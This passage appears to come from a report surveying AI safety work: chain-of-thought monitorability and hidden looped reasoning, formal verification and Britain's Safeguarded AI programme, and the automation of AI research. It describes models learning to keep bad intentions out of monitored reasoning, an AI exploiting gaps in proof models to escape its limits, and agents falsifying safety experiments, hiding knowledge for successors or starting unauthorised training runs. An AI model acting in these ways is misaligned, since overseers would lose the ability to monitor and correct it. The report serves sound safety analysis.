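
The most important commitment by a developer is OpenAI's training rule, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to score the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. If OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway.

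OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly because showing the reasoning to customers would put the company under pressure to make it presentable. It also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the text. But hiding the reasoning prevents outsiders from spotting problems in it. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should hide it.

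The rule is hard to follow, even for a company that believes in it. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Pachocki also says that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

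This is a serious problem for the case against hidden reasoning, because developers could avoid every unreadable architecture and still lose much of the benefit of readable reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls for every leading company to publish how its models' ability to reason without text changes as they get better at predicting text. That would at least show how long readable reasoning might last as a safeguard.

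Training may also make models' reasoning more readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For example, suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to approve or reject a request, which is one bit of uncertainty. After reading the reasoning, the reader is 90 per cent sure that the model will approve. If that confidence is justified, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits of information.

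The method improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and for others whose reasoning they had left alone. It scores the reasoning, which OpenAI tries to avoid, but it rewards information about what the model will do and does not penalise suspicious thoughts. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet established whether the gains would survive further training or hold for a model trying to evade the monitor.

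### Experiments with hidden reasoning

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hidden reasoner called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego built it from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first trained the model on problems with written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden steps, then the first two, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so it could use the hidden steps in whatever way helped it predict that text.

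In their logic test, ProsQA, a model gets a network of facts about which categories belong to which others and must find a path of up to six steps to the right conclusion. The model that reasoned in text often took a wrong turn early and then invented links or reached the wrong conclusion. Coconut became more accurate as it replaced more of its written steps with hidden ones, and it outperformed the model that reasoned in text.

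Hao and colleagues think the hidden steps helped because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. Suppose a fact leads to three categories, only one of which leads to the answer. The model has to name one category if it writes the step down, but a hidden step can represent all three, so the model can rule out the wrong ones later. This helps with problems that require a search.

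Hidden steps also improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Hao and colleagues did not report beating written reasoning on it. Training was awkward because the model had to compute each hidden step before the next. With six hidden steps, each training example required seven passes through the model, one after another.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took the looped approach in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 loops per word in training and could use up to 64 when answering questions. Extra loops greatly improved its results on reasoning tasks, and it learned to use them without examples of written reasoning. The researchers called it a proof of concept.

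These early results did not carry over easily to larger models. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), no earlier hidden method matched written reasoning on mathematics above one billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. The paper's own method, LOTUS, nearly closes the gap at three billion parameters. On GSM8K, its thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning in mathematical expressions and 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning in ordinary sentences.

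The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues developed partly at Microsoft, feeds back the top vector along with the chosen word. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for each word. The table compares models with one billion parameters after they had learned to follow instructions. The numbers in the headings show the amount of text used in each model's main training.

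| Test | Standard, 400 billion words | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion words | Standard, 1 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The full-bandwidth model did better than the standard model trained on the same amount of text, but its main training took 1.5 times as much computing. On three of the four tests, it also beat the model trained on a trillion words, using 60 per cent as much computing. For these results, it processed each question twice before answering.

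This design would be particularly hard to monitor because it still produces ordinary text, which could look much as it does now while more of the reasoning took place in the vectors. The model's written reasoning was often shorter than usual before it learned to follow instructions, which is consistent with that shift. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments do not show how a leading model would behave.

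### GPT-6 Astra

There is no public evidence that any leading model reasons in long chains of hidden steps, as Coconut does. But in September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

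Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops. He replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that it still has to write down much of its reasoning. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model uses three or four loops. It also reports, from an AI model's summary of the research literature, that looped models larger than Geiping's used fewer loops, and that the largest used only two. If more loops bring little benefit at that scale, Astra may not be the start of a race towards deeper hidden reasoning.

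Doubling the depth could still matter. The post cites a rough estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without reasoning in text. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six, though repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Greenblatt was more worried that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no extra training.

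Researchers also disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak, who had since worked at OpenAI, attributed the difficulty to Astra's greater intelligence, not its architecture. Redwood Research finds that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. OpenAI could help settle this by training two similar models, one with loops and one without, and publishing how well monitors read each.

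### Whether a voluntary norm can last

Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Such savings would make a voluntary norm of readable reasoning hard to sustain. Suppose two companies each sell a billion answers a month at 12 cents. An answer costs 10 cents with written reasoning, so each company earns $20 million a month. If one switches to hidden reasoning at 5 cents an answer, it can charge 9 cents, take all the customers and earn $80 million. If the other then switches too and competition lowers the price to 7 cents, each earns $20 million again, but neither has readable reasoning.

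In this example, a company that kept written reasoning could survive a price war only if customers would pay at least 5 cents more for it. Some might, since a business that gives an agent access to its accounts has good reason to want a record of why the agent acted. The savings may also be smaller than the example assumes. The forum post on Astra cites a result in which using a block of layers twice made a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many parameters. A company could give up that gain more easily than a 90 per cent saving.

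Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI's effects at the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. A standard needs a measurable limit, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to set one. It counts the longest chain of basic operations a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard model, this is roughly

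layers × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *n* + 17)

where *d* is the length of the vector, *n* is the length of the text, and both logarithms round up to whole numbers. With 60 layers, a vector of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 words, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Looping all the layers twice gives 9,840, and taking 100 hidden steps gives 492,000. No openly available model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000.

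A company can calculate this depth before it trains a model, but can test monitoring only afterwards. The measure would clearly separate long hidden reasoning from current practice. It is less clear for loops, because a 60-layer model looped twice has the same depth as a 120-layer model without loops. It also doesn't account for training that makes the text itself misleading, so Redwood Research would use it alongside other tests.

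Geoffrey Irving, who also helped write the 2025 paper, doubts that a generous limit would protect anyone. Specialists in the theory of computation told him that a limit on depth does little unless it is very low. Redwood Research responds by treating greater depth as a greater concern instead of assuming that everything below some limit is safe. Even doubling the depth through loops would equal years of growth in the depth of ordinary models.

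Companies may publicly support readable reasoning while their researchers work on alternatives. In December 2026, Microsoft published a safety report arguing that companies should give AI agents more autonomy in research only if people can monitor them. The report quotes the company's draft code of conduct: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". Baronchelli (2026) discusses the report in *Neuralese in plain English* and adds that groups of agents can give ordinary words their own meanings, so keeping the reasoning in English would not be enough.

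A norm also depends on people being able to find out who has broken it. The public learned about Astra's loops from an anonymous source, two days before the model's release. The European Union's code of practice may help, because it turns the 2025 paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing with the EU's AI Office, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Officials would learn from a filing what a company had built, but they would still need to know how much loss of monitorability is too much. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but has not said what the limit is.

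## AI with mathematical guarantees

Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and tests cover only a sample of the situations an AI system will meet, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow. In the 2014 journal issue that Müller introduced, Steve Omohundro proposed building AI systems with proofs of safety. The idea has since gained the support of some of the best-known AI researchers and £59 million in British public funding.

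### Omohundro's scaffolding

Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* argues that systems that pursue goals rationally will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves. Designing the infrastructure to contain such systems will probably take powerful AI, which could be dangerous too. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compares the problem to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is finished. Ancient builders put up a wooden frame first and removed it at the end. Under his strategy, AI developers would start with very limited systems that they could prove safe, then use these to design less limited successors and prove those safe too.

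The first proofs would show that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions, and keeps these limits if it improves itself. Such a system could not act on a drive to gather more computers or money.

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, warned that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". In one case he cites, researchers used a virtual machine to extract a secret key from another, apparently separate one on the same computer. The first machine picked up traces of the second's activity in a part of the processor they shared. A proof that the key was safe would not have ruled out this attack if its model of the computer left that part out. An AI system trying to escape its limits would look for gaps like this, so Omohundro also wanted its goals to favour those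 limits. He accepted that proofs about physical machines can only make failure unlikely, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose mathematical guarantees for much of the world's technology. They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The hardware would check the proof before running the code. DNA synthesis machines and drones would likewise not operate without a proof of safety.

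AI could write both code and a proof that the code meets its specification. Checking the proof would be much easier than finding it. A checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in full. A correct checker rejects false proofs even if a dishonest AI wrote them, so people could use the code without trusting the AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing the specifications, with help from AI. They expect that the finished programs will mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A neural network would learn a skill, and another program would turn that skill into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network learned to add. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote equivalent Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all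 numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data. Most of what a language model can do is much less clear-cut than addition. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to convert all its own knowledge into code might already have to be a general AI, in which case the danger would exist before the safeguard did.

They also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling general AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument is sound for a machine that matches its mathematical description, but a proof does not rule out attacks that the description omits, like the one on the secret key.

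### A proof about one neuron

Suppose a very small neural network adjusts the dose of a drug. Its input *x* is a sensor reading between 0 and 1. Its single neuron computes *h*, the larger of 0 and 2*x* − 1, and the network then changes the dose by *y* = 3*h* − 1 milligrams. The proof has three steps:

- Since *x* is between 0 and 1, 2*x* − 1 is between −1 and 1.
- The neuron replaces negative numbers with 0, so *h* is between 0 and 1.
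- Therefore 3*h* is between 0 and 3, and *y* is between −1 and 2.

The proof that the network will never raise the dose by more than 2 milligrams covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could never do. But it does not establish whether a rise of 2 milligrams would harm the patient, or what happens if a broken sensor reports a reading of 5.

Larger networks are harder to verify because their neurons depend on one another. Suppose a second neuron computes *g*, the larger of 0 and *x*, and the output is *h* − *g*. Both *h* and *g* lie between 0 and 1, so the same method puts the output between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide. Both neurons take the same *x*, so the output stays between −0.5 and 0. To find this exact range, we have to treat readings below and above one half separately. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 neurons could require 2⁵⁰, or more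 than a quadrillion. Verification tools avoid most of these cases, often by computing a wider range instead of the exact one.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proof about the drug dose needs a fact about the sensor, a limit on the dose and a chain of reasoning that connects them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same three parts for AI in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing to meet it. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier approves every output before it takes effect.

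Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
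| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classifies a guarantee as strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, where it can report after a limited time how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 adds a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. A system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it less rigorously. The method behind Bengio's Scientist AI, which weighs many theories, would produce a world model at about level 2.

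A world model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof must then hold in every case. This is safer but can make a system too cautious to be useful. For example, a driverless car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did might never move.

The guarantee also weakens over time. If the world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proven property will hold in reality for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. They also suggest monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

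Tegmark and Omohundro both helped write the 2024 paper, which makes more modest claims than the paper the two wrote by themselves. It recommends a portfolio of methods, including ordinary testing, and accepts that there may be other routes to a guarantee.

### What people have verified

The most impressive results concern ordinary software. Engineers have proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, is correct, an effort that Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan". DARPA, the American defence research agency, used verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

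Results for neural networks are much narrower. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online review, puts the largest verified networks at about one million neurons, and only in special cases. The proofs cover properties such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input will not change the network's answer. Such a proof might show that altering a few pixels cannot make a network misread one photograph of a stop sign, but not that the network reads stop signs correctly in general.

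### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, designed it. According to ARIA (2024), the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate this in one field by the end of the programme, perhaps in balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains.

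ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the budget as £59 million and lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Most develop mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems and what those systems must not do. Vanessa Kosoy, who questioned Critch's priorities in 2020, leads one of the projects.

ARIA had also set aside £18 million of the budget for a team to develop the necessary machine learning. It cancelled this funding in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help, which makes the cancellation a rare case of a funder acting on the replaceability test.

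The money went to software tools that let people and AI agents write models and specifications and check proofs. By May 2026, the programme had also given up hope of early international agreement on gatekeepers, and Nora Ammann had become its director. It now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

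The programme ends in late 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools but still had some to award for applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited bids until July. Ammann argues that verified software can withstand attack, citing DARPA's programme of a decade ago rather than any result from ARIA's own. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes the change of direction as strengthening the foundations for future approaches. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would protect infrastructure from AI, which is a much smaller goal than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general AI.

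### Whether proofs can cover the real world

Doubts about provably safe general AI predate these programmes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computing power. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the fullest criticism, using the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that certain internal bugs would not make the code fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

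Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are far too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly says that such a proof would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

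Dalrymple and colleagues propose a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. Building one does not require simulating a body, but a machine with a list of forbidden pathogens would give no protection against a new one. They also propose an AI that would verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, and Dickson's criticism applies to this second proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it useless. Every other approach to safety also makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the AI's knowledge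 might be spread across a neural network that nobody can read, while a trustworthy proof requires a model that people can audit.

Specifications can fail even when the world model is perfect. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The programmer can fix this by requiring the output to contain the same names as the input, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements for "do no harm". A commenter on Dickson's essay gave a harder example, in which a program sends a series of innocent-looking requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and triggers an undiscovered fault. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the faults of every system the program might contact.

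Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Omohundro responds to such arguments by saying that engineers do not need to verify every possible program and can instead design systems to be easy to verify, using the tested formal models that each branch of engineering already has. He told Dickson's readers that he focused on securing infrastructure, including the hardware AI runs on.

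One reader replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge". His long-term solution requires every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, so it depends on worldwide enforcement as well as mathematics. He expected the period before it was in place to be the most dangerous.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in its proof. A manufacturer could add a secret back door, and the user of an online chatbot has no way to inspect the computer it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ammann still lists this as a problem that needs further work.

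### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived.

The forecast turned out to be too cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic problem in logic called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof that the checking program Lean had verified. A month later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Lean verified that proof too, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly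 poly LP!*

These results weaken one of the main practical objections to proof-carrying code. Proofs about software used to take so much expert labour that hardly anyone wrote them. An AI that can solve famous open problems should be able to do much of this work, although a proof about a large program can be long and tedious in ways that a proof of a mathematical theorem is not.

Specifications have not benefited as much. Mathematicians had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely long before anyone refuted it, so the AI had an exact statement to disprove. Nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an AI to be safe. The refutation also shows the danger of relying on assumptions. Many theorems show that some problem is hard to solve if the hypothesis is true. Their proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard. Similarly, a valid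 proof that an AI is safe would offer no protection if the world model it relied on were wrong.

Suppose a piece of critical software takes one week to specify and ten weeks to prove correct. If AI cuts the proof to an hour, the whole job takes little more than a week, and better theorem provers can hardly shorten it further. Ammann expects the same shift, with trust depending on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using AI to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two versions conflict. It could easily point out the empty list to the programmer in the earlier example, but it is less clear who could tell whether it had found every gap in a specification for a general AI.

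This affects which part of the field deserves more money. AI companies are already improving theorem provers, and better mathematical reasoning is a general capability that could make the danger arrive sooner. ARIA plans to give its tools away, and Dalrymple hopes leading companies will use them to train better models. He sees this as a benefit because a proof checker is harder for a model to fool than a set of tests, but it is also a clear case of capability spillover. Work on specifications, world models and ways for people to audit them is harder to replace. Without it, proofs that are easier to produce will mostly secure software whose purpose is already easy to state.

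## AI that does AI research

Companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. When AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In 2026, RSI became the kind of AI research that people most often proposed to limit.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers a wide range of activities. For years, companies have used AI for modest jobs such as speeding up calculations on their chips and writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, an AI system would build its successor, which would build its own, without any person taking part or understanding what was happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this "full RSI". He thinks AI cannot do it yet but might be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

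### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of computer chips stayed the same. Better software, such as new designs and training methods, gets more out of existing chips. Each improvement makes the automated researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so they find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

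A short equation describes the contest. If *A* is the level of software and *R* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52 per cent. The exponent β shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of software cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent.

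Once AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good supports twice as much research on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. Forethought calls this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes about 11 per cent more time than the last, so progress slows.

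The slower case could still be dangerous because it could leave legislators and safety researchers only months to respond. Forethought expects that, soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run many times more automated researchers than leading human ones. If research effort jumped 100-fold and λ were 0.6, software would improve about 16 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take six months would take about 12 days. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times better, would take about 86 days with β at 0.5 and 193 days with β at 0.75, compared with five years at the old pace.

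### What is known about the exponents

Past progress gives a rough estimate of λ/β. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of improving it. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, and progress will accelerate after automation if this ratio is above 1.

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, so the same result needs half as much computing. This is a compromise between doubling times of about eight months for training models and about four months for running them. The training estimate has a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months, and the running estimate includes savings from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. If research effort took eight months to double, λ/β would be 8/6, or 1.33, and progress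 would accelerate. If it took five months, λ/β would be 0.83, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster than that number.

This method leaves out the computing power available for experiments, which also grew quickly. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true ratio is lower. Measuring only efficiency also makes the estimate too low, because it leaves out new abilities, such as those that models gained from training on human feedback. Forethought thinks these may have mattered more than efficiency.

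Not every field keeps improving. In one analysis of algorithms from across computer science, nearly half of the types became hardly any more efficient on large problems over several decades. Forethought gives more weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers, but we cannot tell from a trend of about ten years how many improvements remain.

Limited computing power could also slow the loop directly. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, a 100-fold rise in the number of researchers would speed up progress far less than 16-fold. Training each new generation of models also takes months. Forethought expects both limits to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training.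 Doubling efficiency could cut a four-month training run to two months, although a developer might prefer to train a larger model instead.

If the loop works without more chips, it also weakens the many regulatory proposals that require safety tests for models built with more than a set amount of computing. As software improves, developers could build equally dangerous models with less computing and stay below the limit.

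### A red line and two thresholds

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that no AI should be able to improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Someone who approves a thousand changes to a program each day without reading them would satisfy the red line's wording.

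Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety organisations, held a two-day workshop to find more practical rules. The 20 participants came from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. They agreed on two thresholds and on two recommendations for AI developers to carry out before reaching each.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. For example, a company that does 100 units of work a month has crossed the threshold if its output would fall to 60 without agents but only to 70 after the layoffs.

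An agent with bad goals inside such a company could falsify a safety experiment, hide dangerous knowledge in training data that it writes for its successor, or fail to report another model's misbehaviour. The workshop therefore recommended that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, even when agents do most of the work. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

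AI crosses the second threshold if agents could improve themselves or other systems so much within about a year that they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The threshold applies only if they could do this with help from no more than a handful of people and with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. Before AI crosses it, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They should also be able to prevent spies, employees and the AI itself from stealing their software. Theft would be especially dangerous because a stolen model could go on improving.

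Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as aids to communication, which do not bind anyone or trigger any action. They also accept that AI may never reach the second threshold. Their recommendations would make automated research easier to monitor and harder to steal from, but would not limit how much of it a company does. They warn that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when they wrote would not finish until 2027.

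### Growing concern among researchers

In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who can see unpublished results but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The group disagreed about red lines, but almost everyone favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding or research models for themselves. If they are right, tests done just before a model's public release would miss the models that matter most.

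A year later, in September 2026, some of the people in charge of the research issued a joint warning in a white paper. The group included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports their estimate that AI with expert research skills could give one developer a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

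They did not regard this as certain, and named much the same obstacles as Forethought, including limited computing, diminishing returns and slow training runs. But they wanted governments to be able to see how far companies had automated their research, and to have a way of slowing or pausing it. This goes further than the 2025 workshop, which asked developers to report risks but did not ask them to prepare for a pause. The white paper's reason for acting early is that an explosion might leave no time to react. A government loses little by building a means to pause that it never needs, but it may not be able to undo the mistake of failing to build one that it does need.

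### What AI researchers can do so far

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose independent assessments Anthropic agreed to in October 2026. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If so, giving up AI would slow Anthropic by nearly half, roughly as much as laying off half its researchers might. That puts Anthropic close to the workshop's first threshold and possibly past it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

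According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 per cent of the company's code. An eightfold rise in code can be consistent with a less than twofold rise in the speed of progress. If writing code takes half of a research project's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 56 per cent of its original time. That makes it about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast.

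The evidence is less clear for the remaining work, which includes choosing experiments and judging their results. Forethought noted in March 2025 that AI could outperform human experts at some AI research tasks within a two-hour limit, but that people did better with more time. The models it was describing are now old. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic reports that its models have rapidly become proficient at open-ended tasks from its technical staff's work that require a model to come up with several approaches and choose among them. However, Anthropic is judging its own models, and choosing an approach to a set task differs from deciding which question is worth studying.

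How soon AI could take over all of the research depends heavily on whether this judgement improves as fast as coding has. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at a large scale, which AI can learn from feedback because developers can run the large experiment and measure the result. The second is knowing whether a better score means a model is better at anything people care about, and feedback on that is slow and unreliable. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model in *AI Takeoff* predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all office work in June 2027. If AI improves only a sixth as fast at the second kind, the predicted date moves to February 2029.

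*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) treats METR's findings as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. The speed-up METR measured is already large enough to bring the danger much closer. But it does not show that AI research will keep accelerating, because a company could double its speed once by automating its coding and then take years to automate the rest of its research. Repeating METR's assessment with each new generation of models would help to distinguish a one-time gain from continuing acceleration.

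### Amodei's waiting period

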